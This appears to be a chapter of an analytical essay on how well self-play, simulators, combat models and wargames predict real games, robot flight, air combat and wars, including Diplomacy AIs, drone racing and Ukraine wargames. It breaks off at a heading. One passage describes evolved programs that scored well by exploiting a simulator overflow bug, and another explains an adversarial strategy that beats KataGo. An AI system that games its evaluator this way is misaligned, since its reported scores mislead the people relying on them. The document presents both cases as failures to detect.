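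Chess suits this method unusually well. The simulator is exact, as it is for Go, and a lost game uses only some electricity. The program also needs no information about its opponent, because one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that two-player games of this kind have a strategy that, if the game is balanced, won't lose on average against any opponent. Good self-play methods move towards that strategy.

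The resulting skill is narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero was trained from scratch for each game.

### Games with other people in them

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at once. An attack usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves alone. A player's score is

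score = (own centres)² ÷ (sum of every player's centres squared),

and seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play. On a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. On the full game, it did much worse among players it had not trained with. One copy of DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored only 11%. DORA was not a weak player, though, since one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.

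The likely explanation is that DORA had learned its own conventions. Two players attacking a third have to agree on whose unit advances and whose supports it, and a support order that doesn't match the attack is wasted. Either arrangement works if everybody expects it, but a program that practises only against itself can't learn which one other players expect. When the researchers trained DORA a second time from a different random start, each version scored only 3 to 8% among six copies of the other.

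A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added human games to the training. Their program, Diplodocus, still learned by self-play, but it rated each plan by

expected score − λ × (distance from human play),

where the distance measures how far the plan departs from what a network trained to imitate people would do. A large λ gives a player who behaves like a typical human, and a small λ gives one who mostly tries to win. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a mixture of values, then uses a small λ for its own moves. In effect, it plays to win against people who behave like people.

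The team tested four programs in 200 games against 62 people. Each game had six humans and one program, and the humans didn't know which player was the program.

| Program | Use of human games in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Strong pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat a model that imitates people | 23% | 6 |
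| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Each program played only 50 games, so the scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points. As Bakhtin and colleagues say, the scores are too imprecise to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, which is decent evidence that the human games mattered.

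A network trained on human games drifted away from human conventions when it then learned through unrestricted self-play, and it got worse at predicting people's moves. The researchers had to keep pulling it towards human play throughout training.

Old records of Diplomacy games were enough to prepare a program to play with strangers, which supports the claim that existing data can replace new experiments. But those records included complete games with every order written down, and the team could set aside about 630 of them just to check predictions. Governments have left no comparable record of nuclear crises, so a language model that plays a leader in a crisis wargame has to rely on memoirs and histories.

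### Superhuman programs with amateur weaknesses

Self-play can leave serious gaps in a program's skill, even in a two-player game with an exact simulator. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by self-play, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat KataGo. The opponent plays ordinary Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it won 973 of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that ran 4,096 steps of search before each move.

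The attack beats the Go program KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo wrongly rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used the same strategy to win 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. The original attacker then won only 118 of 2,000 games when the new network played without looking ahead, and none of 400 when the network looked ahead. But after further training, the attacker learned to beat the updated networks too. DORA, which had outplayed top humans in two-player Diplomacy, had a similar weakness. An opponent trained specifically against it won about 90% of the time.

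Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and a program training by self-play reaches only those that its own style of play leads to. More computing first adds practice in positions similar to these. An AI military planner trained against copies of itself might have the same problem and lose to a strategy that no competent officer would try. However, finding the weakness in the Go program KataGo took a great deal of practice against it, and an enemy might not get that practice before a war.

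### Getting a skill out of the simulator

Nobody knows the exact rules that govern a robot's movement, so its simulator contains guesses about friction, motor strength and the delay between a command and a movement. A system trained in the simulator may come to depend on any of these guesses. Engineers reduce the problem with ordinary calibration. They weigh the parts, time the motors, and put the results into the simulator.

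Engineers can also make the learner less sensitive to real-world conditions they don't know. In domain randomisation, the simulator changes its settings for each practice run, perhaps making the body heavier or a motor slower, so the learner has to find behaviour that works across the whole range. In *Deep Drone Racing*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) randomised the lighting and the look of the gates in simulated images. Their drone then flew through real gates without further training. Earlier versions had needed a lot of real flight data, which *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) calls tedious to collect.

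The ranges still have to include the real values, or come close to them. If a simulator has ten uncertain properties and each range independently has a 90% chance of containing the real value, all ten do so only 35% of the time. Widening the ranges helps, but a controller trained to handle a very wide variety of drones may fly all of them cautiously. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from Norway's defence research institute, lets air-combat agents train in several different simulators, which makes an agent less likely to depend on an error found in only one of them.

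Engineers can also run the real machine, record where it departs from the forecast, and fit a correction:

real motion ≈ simulator's prediction + learned correction.

This method uses real data efficiently, because the learned correction only has to cover the simulator's errors. The data can still be hard to get. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia used the method in their ASAP project to teach a humanoid robot athletic movements such as jumps. The movements overheated the motors and damaged two robots, so the team recorded too little data to fit a correction for the whole body and fitted one only for the ankles.

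#### Learners that exploit the simulator

In the 1990s the Swedish computer scientist Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to write programs that control the brakes on an arresting cable, which catches an aircraft as it lands. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared quickly, even for heavy bombers. They applied a braking force so large that it overflowed the number the simulator used to store it, and the force registered as zero. The simulator therefore gave its best score to a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues retell the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, along with many like it.

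Feldt investigated because the results looked too good, and suspiciously good results are still one of the best warning signs. Engineers also replay the winning behaviour and look for anything odd, such as energy that appears from nowhere. They can rerun it with shorter time steps or in someone else's simulator, since a trick that relies on a bug will often stop working under those changes. None of these checks catches an error that every simulator shares, so someone also has to try the behaviour on a real machine.

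### Racing drones

In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel reported the first win by an autonomous drone against human champions in a physical sport. Their system, Swift, raced three champions on a seven-gate course and won 15 of 25 races. Its fastest lap was half a second faster than the best human lap. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with the opponent or a gate.

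Swift got about a month of simulated flying in under an hour on a desktop computer. The team then flew the controller on the real track while motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's actual position. For each track, they used 800 to 1,000 measurements from a few flights to correct the simulated motion, and corrected the simulated camera errors in a similar way. Swift then trained further in the improved simulator before racing.

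Swift is probably the best case for simulation in robotics, because a few real flights replaced a month of flying. But the course was fixed and known in advance, and a drone is a simple machine whose crashes are cheap. The human pilots could also keep racing after a crash if their drones still worked, which Swift wasn't trained to do.

Later systems have had to handle more real-world conditions themselves. *Dream to Fly* (2025) trained a controller that turns images directly into commands and tested it on a real drone, but with computer-generated images instead of camera images. *SkyDreamer* (2025) used a real camera. Its drone reached 21 metres per second, handled poor-quality images, and adjusted its path as the battery ran down.

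*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a harder transfer, in which a small aeroplane learned in simulation to fly into a moving target. Early flights went badly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the controller or the vision system was at fault. They replaced the target with a virtual one whose position the computer knew exactly. The controller then flew much as it had in simulation, in six encounters with a stationary target and eight with a moving one. This suggested that the vision system had caused the earlier problems.

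The flights also exposed a gap in the simulator training, where each run ended when the aeroplane reached its target. A real aeroplane keeps flying after it passes through a virtual target. The controller had not been trained for this and sometimes turned violently back towards the target.

### AI pilots

Air combat is the public case closest to the strategic skills at issue, because it involves an opponent who is trying to win. It also suits simulation, because engineers understand how aircraft fly much better than how wars unfold.

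#### The simulated contest

In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s at close range. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Futurism reports that it had been through more than 4 billion simulations, or about 12 years of flying. That is about a tenth of a second per simulation, so the 4 billion are probably single steps, not whole fights.

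*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, lists "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features. The agent always knew exactly where its opponent was, whereas a real pilot has to look or rely on sensors.

Heron's agent tended to fly straight at its enemy while firing, and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. US training rules normally forbid head-on attacks and require 500 feet of separation. The agent had learned in a simulation where collisions killed nobody, and it wasn't exploiting a bug. An air force might accept the same risk with a cheap drone in a real war. With only five fights, the human pilot also had little time to look for a weakness like the one Pelrine used against KataGo. He survived the opening passes only in the last fight, after changing his tactics.

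#### From the simulator to the sky

AI agents first flew a real fighter in December 2022, with a safety pilot aboard. The aircraft was the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. At first, the agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Shield AI, which had bought Heron in 2021, was one of the agents' four developers.

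The X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when it first fought a crewed F-16. The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software along the way, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the agents were reprogrammed almost daily, and an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said they could fly again within hours of an update. The constant changes suggest that the team learned a lot from each flight. However, the number of lines changed is a poor measure of how wrong the simulator was, since correcting one bad number may take a single line and adding a safety rule may take thousands.

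In the live dogfights, the two aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, twenty times the distance of Heron's closest passes. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI. The Washington Times (2024) notes that neither DARPA nor the laboratory said who won. The flights are therefore good evidence that an agent trained in simulation can control a fighter safely near another aircraft, but they don't show that it kept the superiority seen in the 5–0 simulated win.

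Tests in 2026 removed some of the simulator's other advantages. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April the X-62A, carrying an infrared sensor, intercepted a crewed T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights. The AI had to locate the target from noisy, incomplete live sensor data. By July an agent was also flying an ordinary F-16, which engineers had fitted with a control kit without changing the aircraft's core software.

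In Sweden, Saab has tested AI agents for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots use radar and missiles against aircraft they can't see. It flew an agent from the German company Helsing on a Gripen E fighter three times in 2025. In November 2026, it announced that its own agent had controlled a Gripen E in similar scenarios (Singsit, 2026, *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*). Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes Saab's agents as trained in simulation.

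The outcome of long-range air combat depends more on what each side can detect and how far its missiles reach than on how the aircraft handle. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) says that data from real combat aircraft are scarce, costly and often classified, and that more of an agent's skill carries over to a real aircraft if the simulated sensors and weapons closely match real ones. James Valpiani, who managed the American programme, said in a DARPA announcement (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern war. Test flights against friendly pilots can correct a country's model of its own aircraft, but they can't show how well a rival's newest radar works or what orders the rival's pilots have.

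## Combat models and wargames compared with real wars

A war is harder to simulate than a dogfight, which lasts minutes and involves a few aircraft whose behaviour engineers understand well. A war involves thousands of vehicles, the supplies that keep them moving, and soldiers who may fight much harder or give up much sooner than anyone expected. Armed forces simulate wars with combat models and wargames. A combat model is a set of equations or a program that computes losses, movement and a winner from the forces on each side. In a wargame, people make the decisions, and rules or umpires settle the results. Players may use a computer to work out who hit whom, but Rubel points out in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that a program that runs without players is not a wargame.

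Wargamers often deny that games predict anything. Rubel, who ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, gives the usual reason, which is that thousands of small accidents outside any commander's control affect a war, so even the right decision doesn't guarantee success. He calls a game's results "indicative" at best, meaning they show what might happen and what might cause it. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) goes further and leaves prediction out of its working definition of a valid game, so a game could meet the definition and still be wrong about the next war. The definition requires that the sponsor's questions suit a game and shape its design, that the players follow the design, that the reporting is honest and complete, and that the sponsor accepts the game as valid.

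But Rubel also says that valid knowledge helps a commander tell good decisions from bad ones, and is predictive to that extent. An admiral who learns from a game that night landings work is relying on a forecast that later events can show to be right or wrong.

Rubel lists several ways games mislead. Players take more risks than real commanders because nobody dies and they don't need to save forces for later. In many games, the umpires work backwards from a situation the sponsor wants to study, so the outcome isn't evidence of who would win. In a Naval War College game in 2000, a small group played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it to decide quickly. The commanders below it struck first and won a crushing victory, and the organisers concluded that fast, networked decisions were very beneficial. Rubel rejects that conclusion because the group behaved so unlike a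 real national leadership.

### Lanchester's square law

Many combat models compute losses with equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the best-known result in a few lines. Suppose there are R red units and G green units, each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red units an hour. Then

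dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives

rR² − gG² = constant.

In Lanchester's square-law model, each side's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, so numbers count for more than quality. The difference between the two sides' strengths stays constant throughout the battle, so the side that starts stronger wins.

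If 1,000 troops fight 800 equally effective troops, the larger side wipes out the smaller one and has 600 troops left, since 1,000² − 800² = 600². To fight to a draw, the smaller side's troops would have to be (1,000 ÷ 800)² = 1.5625 times as effective.

The square law assumes aimed fire, in which every soldier can pick a target. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a more crowded enemy is easier to hit, so each side's losses depend on the product of the two sides' numbers. This gives Lanchester's linear law, in which strength is effectiveness times numbers rather than numbers squared.

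| Effectiveness of the 800, relative to the 1,000 | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Larger side wins, 600 left | Larger side wins, 200 left |
| 1.4 | Larger side wins, 322 left | Smaller side wins, 86 left |
| 1.5 | Larger side wins, 200 left | Smaller side wins, 133 left |
| 1.6 | Smaller side wins, 122 left | Smaller side wins, 175 left |

A planner who used the square law and estimated the smaller side's effectiveness at 1.5 when it was 1.6, an error of only 6%, would predict the wrong winner. Nobody can measure the fighting quality of an untested army that precisely. The planner could also predict the wrong winner by choosing the wrong law, even if every number were right.

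Tactics can also reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 green units, each three times as effective as a red one, meet 2,000 red units. If everyone fights at once, red wins with 1,000 units left. If green catches the red units in two separate groups of 1,000, green wins with 577 left. The equations can't predict whether the green commander will achieve this.

### Fitting the equations to Kursk and the Ardennes

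For a long time nobody could test these laws properly, because most records gave only the forces at the start and end of a battle. That changed when researchers compiled daily figures for the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944 and for Kursk, the great tank battle of 1943. Analysts then fitted a general formula,

daily losses = a × (enemy numbers)^p × (own numbers)^q,

with a separate value of a for each side. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law has both equal to 1. With p = 0 and q = 1, a side's losses depend only on its own size, which is known as the logarithmic law.

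The analysts disagreed about which Lanchester law was right. Jerome Bracken used ten days of the Ardennes campaign and favoured the linear law. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. He favoured the logarithmic law. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain that the analysts disagreed because many versions of the formula fit about equally well and none of the basic laws fits particularly well.

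The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 if the formula reproduces every day's losses and 0 if it does no better than assuming average losses every day. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that Lucas and Turkes got values of only about 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk.

Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, got a much better fit by counting only the units that were fighting each day. R² rose to 0.62 for the linear law and 0.54 for the logarithmic law, but only 0.29 for the square law, which was meant for modern aimed fire. The better fit makes sense, since a division resting behind the lines neither inflicts nor suffers casualties. But it doesn't help a forecaster much, because nobody knows before a battle which units will be fighting each day.

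The formula's exponents depended heavily on the fitting method, even on the same data. One method that Dinges tried gave p = 1.7 and q = 0.5, so that the enemy's numbers mattered most, while another gave p = 0.57 and q = 1.69, so that a side's own numbers mattered most. Better analysis or more computing power couldn't do much about this, because there were only 14 usable days of data and too many formulas fitted them.

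Lucas and Dinges later divided Kursk into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the German withdrawal. All three laws then reached an R² of about 0.8, but so did a model that ignored troop numbers and used the average losses in each phase. By Pincombe and colleagues' account, Lanchester's laws therefore added nothing once the analyst knew the kind of fighting in each phase.

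Pincombe and colleagues also found that, for most of the battle, the number of German troops was unrelated to how much small-arms ammunition they fired. Soviet losses correlated closely (0.89) with that ammunition multiplied by the number of Soviet troops. A likely reason Lanchester's equations fit poorly is therefore that they use the number of soldiers as a proxy for the amount of shooting, which didn't work at Kursk.

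In all of these results, the analysts fitted the formula to the same days they scored it on, so a forecast of the next battle would probably do worse. MacKay thinks the variety of fitted exponents shows that such models are little use for predicting a particular battle, but he still values Lanchester's equations for thinking clearly about when the size of a force matters.

### When extra troops lose the battle

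Larger combat models add rules for commanders' decisions, and these rules can produce strange results. In 1991 James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation studied a very simple model in which each side called for reinforcements when the battle reached certain thresholds. They found that giving one side more troops could turn its victory into a defeat.

An invented example shows how adding troops can turn a win into a loss. Blue has 800 troops at the front and 400 in reserve, and faces 1,000 equally effective Reds. Blue's commander sends in the reserve at the start if Red outnumbers the front line by more than 1.2 to 1. Red's advantage is 1.25 to 1, so Blue fights with 1,200 troops and wins under the square law with 663 left. If Blue has 50 more troops at the front, Red's advantage falls to 1.18 to 1, and the commander holds the reserve back. Red destroys the 850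 troops at the front and has 527 left, then beats the reserve too.

Dewar and his colleagues found that the reversals generally disappeared when they fixed the timing of reinforcements in advance. But real commanders react to how a battle is going, so fixing the timing makes the model less realistic.

An optimiser can exploit these reversals, like other flaws in a simulator, by choosing a plan that wins only because of where a threshold happens to lie. Computers can easily expose such a plan by running the model thousands of times with slightly different inputs.

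Wargames are rarely run more than once, so luck can decide the result. Rubel describes a classroom game in which a small fleet wrecked a larger one because its player rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The losing player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" The chance of five such rolls in a row is 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand.

### Dupuy's models and the Gulf War

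Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, built his models from historical battles. His Quantified Judgment Model scores each side's weapons, then adjusts the totals for factors such as terrain, surprise and troop quality. He developed it using 60 Second World War engagements. *Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (Lawrence, 2010) reports how the model performed afterwards.

| Date of test | Engagements | Result |
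|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 21 from north-west Europe, 1944–45 | 95% accuracy |
| 1973–79 | 52 from the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 | Over 90% accuracy |
| 1979 | 66, of which 35 came from the earlier Second World War set | Right winner in about 85%; errors of 15% in speed of advance, up to 40% in casualties and about 80% in tank losses |

Lawrence works for the Dupuy Institute, which sells the successor to this model, so he is assessing his own organisation's product. In his notes on the early tests, he admits that he isn't sure what the 95% measures. No report on that test ever appeared. The scores also seem to come from after Dupuy had corrected the model in response to the tests, which would make the test battles part of the calibration.

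A score of 85% is also hard to judge without a simple rule to compare it with, and Lawrence doesn't provide one. Suppose attackers won 75% of these engagements. Someone who always predicted an attacker win would be wrong 25% of the time and the model 15% of the time, so the model's skill would be 1 − 15 ÷ 25 = 0.4. That would be useful, but much less impressive than 85% sounds.

In 1996 the Institute ran a better test of the successor model, on 76 smaller engagements from 1918 onwards. Other historians had assembled the data for other purposes, and nobody adjusted the model beforehand. Later tests on Kursk were less independent. The model includes a multiplier for the difference in quality between German and Soviet troops, which the testers raised from 2.5 to 3.0 partly because of the results of a study a year earlier. Three of the Kursk engagements had also been in that study. Even so, Dupuy's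 models have been tested more than most. Lawrence says that most of the combat models in use at the Pentagon had never had any validation.

By the late 1980s, Pentagon officials had noticed that official casualty estimates for nearly the same scenario kept changing. *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns* (Kuhn, 1992) describes a four-year study that compared such estimates with records from the Second World War, Korea and the Middle East. The study found that the estimating methods and simulations of the time failed to reproduce important patterns in real casualty rates.

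The 1991 war against Iraq tested forecasts made before the fighting. Dupuy gave his prediction to Congress in December 1990, a month before the war began. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020), a study by a US Army officer, compares his prediction with the estimate of the Third Army, the headquarters that planned the ground campaign.

| | Third Army | Dupuy | Actual |
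|---|---|---|---|
| Americans killed or wounded | Up to 20,000 in the first five days | 3,337 | 519 |
| Length of the war | Six months | 42 days | 100 hours of ground combat |

Dupuy's casualty forecast was more than six times too high, and the Third Army's worst case was nearly 39 times too high. Anderson concludes that Dupuy's forecast was more accurate because he used more data and measured more of the factors in combat power. Dupuy's forecast of the war's length may also have been more accurate than it appears in the table, since the whole war, including the initial bombing, lasted about six weeks.

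However, one success is limited evidence. Lawrence says Dupuy's was the lowest public estimate of American casualties. The war went so well for the United States that the lowest estimate was bound to come closest, whatever method produced it.

Both forecasts relied on a judgment of how hard the Iraqi army would fight, and that army largely collapsed. According to Anderson, the Third Army's overestimate led planners to give medical support priority over combat power when they allocated scarce transport and supplies.

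### What the rule books assumed

A wargame's rules contain many forecasts, such as the chance that a certain gun will destroy a certain tank. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, compares Cold War rule books that have since become public. Their forecasts for the same events differ greatly.

| Rules | Chance that a Soviet T-62 destroys a stationary British Chieftain tank at 750 metres | Chance that an American TOW missile destroys a stationary T-62 at 750 metres |
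|---|---|---|
| British Army Desert Wargame (1978) | 96% per shot | Not compared |
| Firefight (US, 1976) | 69% per 40-second turn | 83% |
| Contact! (Canada, 1980) | 50% per 30-second turn | 50% |
| Dunn Kempf (US, 1977) | 6% per 30-second turn | 26% |

These figures aren't quite comparable, because the 96% is for a single shot and the others are for a whole turn. If a crew can fire more than once in a turn, the real difference is even larger. Contact! was developed from Dunn Kempf, yet its chance for the tank gun is eight times as high. The rule books' figures for how much a tank gains by hiding its hull behind a slope also vary, from 10% to 42%.

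Under Lanchester's square law, a sixteenfold difference in effectiveness matters as much as a fourfold difference in numbers. Officers who trained with different wargame rules could therefore have learned opposite lessons about whether to stand and fight.

Curry doesn't try to show which figure was right, but he cites *The Stress of Battle*, a 2006 historical study. It found that soldiers shoot about ten times worse in battle than in realistic exercises, and about ten times worse in exercises than on a firing range. A modeller with perfect range data could therefore overestimate how well soldiers shoot in battle by a factor of about a hundred. A country at peace can't collect the missing combat data.

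Other errors came from leaving things out. Curry played a hobby game that, unusually, tracked supplies, and found that the Soviet-led forces didn't have enough trucks to invade Western Europe. By 1980 a Soviet tank division on the attack needed 1,073 tons of supplies a day and had 1,500 vehicles to carry them, up from 250 before 1973. Curry calculates that an invasion before the mid-1970s would have stalled within three days if NATO had fought back. The professional games of the period that he could examine didn't include this problem. His conclusion rests on a game and some arithmetic, and no war ever tested it, but NATO could have counted the trucks without a war.

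Sometimes evidence against a wargame's rules was already available from real combat. Under the British War Office's rules of 1896, umpires had to treat a frontal cavalry charge against artillery as practicable, though with heavy losses. British cavalry had made such a charge in the Crimea in 1854, the Charge of the Light Brigade, and had suffered heavy casualties for no military gain.

Modern computer training simulations have subtler faults. Curry watched soldiers use Virtual Battlespace 3, which runs in real time, and noticed that after storming a building they reorganised much faster than real troops do. The players were sitting together in a quiet room, whereas real soldiers would be shaken, half deaf and scattered in the dust.

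### The Naval War College and the Pacific War

The most famous claim for wargaming is about the games that the US Naval War College played between the world wars. In 1950 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the College that its students had played out the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikazes, the Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships.

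Curry compared the College's rules and scenarios from 1936 with what happened in the Pacific.

| Games of 1936 | Pacific War, 1941–45 |
|---|---|
| A decisive battle between the main fleets | Many smaller battles, with air power dominant |
| Most gun battles by day | Most gun battles by night, at which the Japanese were skilled |
| Aircraft in a minor role | Aircraft in a major role |
| Central control of the fleet | A need for captains to act on their own |
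| No convoys | Convoys important |
| No allowance for Japan's Long Lance torpedo | Torpedoes with a range of 20,000 metres, comparable to that of a cruiser's guns |

The rules left out the torpedo because of a failure of intelligence, as Curry says. The people who wrote them couldn't include a weapon they didn't know about. Until 1943, the Americans didn't understand the torpedo's range and thought submarines had torpedoed their cruisers.

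Both Nimitz and Curry can be right. Curry warns against judging the games by their rules alone, since designers had to cover unlikely battles as well as likely ones. Officers who play hundreds of different games will meet most of what can happen, and will be less surprised when some of it does. But games that cover nearly every possibility don't show which one to prepare for, as a forecast would. Nimitz was also speaking five years after the war, to the institution that had run the games, and people remember their expectations as more accurate than they were.

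The best wartime example in Curry's review had a steady supply of real data. From 1942, Captain Gilbert Roberts and a team from the Women's Royal Naval Service used a floor in Liverpool to re-enact recent U-boat attacks. They worked out from the escort captains' reports where the submarine must have been, then looked for the manoeuvre most likely to catch it. They taught the manoeuvre to other captains, whose experiences at sea went into later games. The games probably saved ships by reducing trial and error in battle, but the team couldn't have started without reports of real attacks.

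Curry concludes that professional games are usually wrong about much of a future conflict but still valuable, because designing a game forces people to analyse a problem thoroughly, and playing one gives them practice at making decisions and seeing a conflict from the other side. These benefits don't require an accurate forecast, but the evidence for them is weaker than Curry suggests. Much of it is anecdotes and approval from the people who commissioned the games, and he cites no trial comparing officers who played with similar officers who did not.

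### Games about Ukraine

Curry also looks at two commercial games about a war in Ukraine. *Ukraine Crisis* appeared in March 2014, as Russia was annexing Crimea, and its designer later called it "half right and half wrong". *Millennium Wars: Ukraine*, from 2003, had Russia sending about 150,000 troops and NATO sending as many to oppose them. In 2020 Curry judged its assumptions about scale completely wrong, because the fighting since 2014 had mostly involved small units. Two years later Russia invaded with at least as many troops as the game had assumed, although NATO sent none.

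Marine Corps University ran a four-day wargame of a Russian invasion of Ukraine during the two weeks before the real one. *The Wargame Before the War* (Lacey, Barrick and Barrick, 2022) compares the game with the actual invasion. In both, Russian forces advanced on Kyiv along both sides of the Dnieper river, tried to bypass Kharkiv to the north, and moved fastest out of Crimea. The number of air and missile strikes in the first 24 hours was almost the same.

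The game was badly wrong about the air war. Its Russian players concentrated their strikes on Ukraine's air force and air defences, and had virtually wiped out the air force by the third day while losing 30 to 40 of their own aircraft. In the real war, Russia spread its strikes over many kinds of target, and on the fifth day Ukraine was reportedly still flying more than 30 sorties a day. Lacey and colleagues expected the Russian army to learn from its early mistakes and renew its advance, but about a month later it withdrew from around Kyiv.

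These three authors had run the game or played in it, and they compared it with only the first few days of the war. Russia had already massed its armies on the border, so anyone with a map and satellite pictures could have guessed some of the routes. They also write that almost everything in the war either happened in the game or came up in the players' discussions. Like Nimitz's remark, this credits the game with every possibility anyone mentioned. Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* calls the game "remarkably prescient" and describes how the university reopened it in the war's second month to study resistance in a Russian-occupied Ukraine.

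In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, RAND researchers Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) compared RAND's wargames with a war that RAND hadn't simulated. The games had mostly been about a Russian attack on the Baltic states, in which Russian forces often won quickly. The researchers found that the Russian army in Ukraine had worse equipment and training than they had expected, ran into supply problems very early, and couldn't repeat on a large scale what it had done on a small scale in Syria and the Donbas. But they had assumed in the games that Russia would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO than it did for Ukraine, where it expected a quick collapse. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the Russian army of 2022 but weaker evidence about the accuracy of the Baltic games.

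American planners overrated the Iraqi army in 1990, and Western analysts overrated the Russian army in 2022. But the US Navy had earlier underrated Japan's torpedoes and its skill at night fighting, so lowering every estimate of an enemy's strength would be a mistake.

Zwarts (2026), in *Can we wargame our way out of war with Russia?*, reports how often matrix games correctly predicted Russian decisions in the first three months of the war in Ukraine. In these games, players argue for what should happen next and an umpire decides. The predictions were correct 23%, 55% or 75% of the time, and senior experts were not the best players. Zwarts doesn't explain how she counted a correct prediction or how well a simple guess would have done, so the figures are hard to interpret.

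Researchers at FFI, Norway's defence research institute, collected experts' checkable predictions about the war in Ukraine from the media and found that 80% came true. Always predicting "no change" would also have scored 80%, so by the usual measure the experts showed no skill. Many of the predictions were about very unlikely events, such as the use of nuclear weapons, for which "no" is usually the right answer. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) describes a report by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien that faults the US policy community for failing to foresee how the invasion would probably go.

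Games about Taiwan can't yet be checked against a real war. In the best-known public one, the Center for Strategic and International Studies played out a Chinese invasion 24 times. The invasion failed in most runs, with heavy losses on all sides. Repeating the game deals with Rubel's worry about lucky dice and shows which assumptions matter most, but it can't reveal an error that every run shares, such as a wrong estimate of how well a missile works.

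### The games nobody can check

Curry found that most Cold War games about whole campaigns are still classified, lost or otherwise unavailable. The available records may be quite unlike the rest. Secret games may have been more accurate because their designers had better intelligence about the enemy, or worse because secrecy protected bad games from criticism. Downes-Martin and colleagues warn that sponsors and designers under career pressure can produce games that look valid but mislead the people who rely on them.

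People are also more likely to hear about games that succeeded. If 20 teams run games about a coming war, and each has a 10% chance of matching its opening week by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will match. A team whose game matches has much more reason to publish than the others. Lacey and colleagues' article appeared a week into the war, and there is no public count of the other games that armed forces and universities had played about the same invasion.

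The protein-structure contests avoid this problem by collecting every prediction before anyone sees the answer. An army could secretly seal the forecasts from all its games and score every one after a war. Curry asks for comprehensive studies of large samples of old games, which would also help if the archives were opened. Either method would give a fairer picture of how often games are right, but even a large collection of forecasts could be scored against only a few wars.

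## Experiments on simulating how people decide

Wars are too rare to show how often a simulation predicts human decisions correctly. Strikes, boardroom disputes and business negotiations are much more common, and researchers can look up how they ended. In the 1980s the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong had volunteers act out such conflicts to see whether they reached the same decisions as the people involved. More recently, researchers have tried replacing the volunteers with language models, which can simulate thousands of people cheaply.

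### Acting out real conflicts

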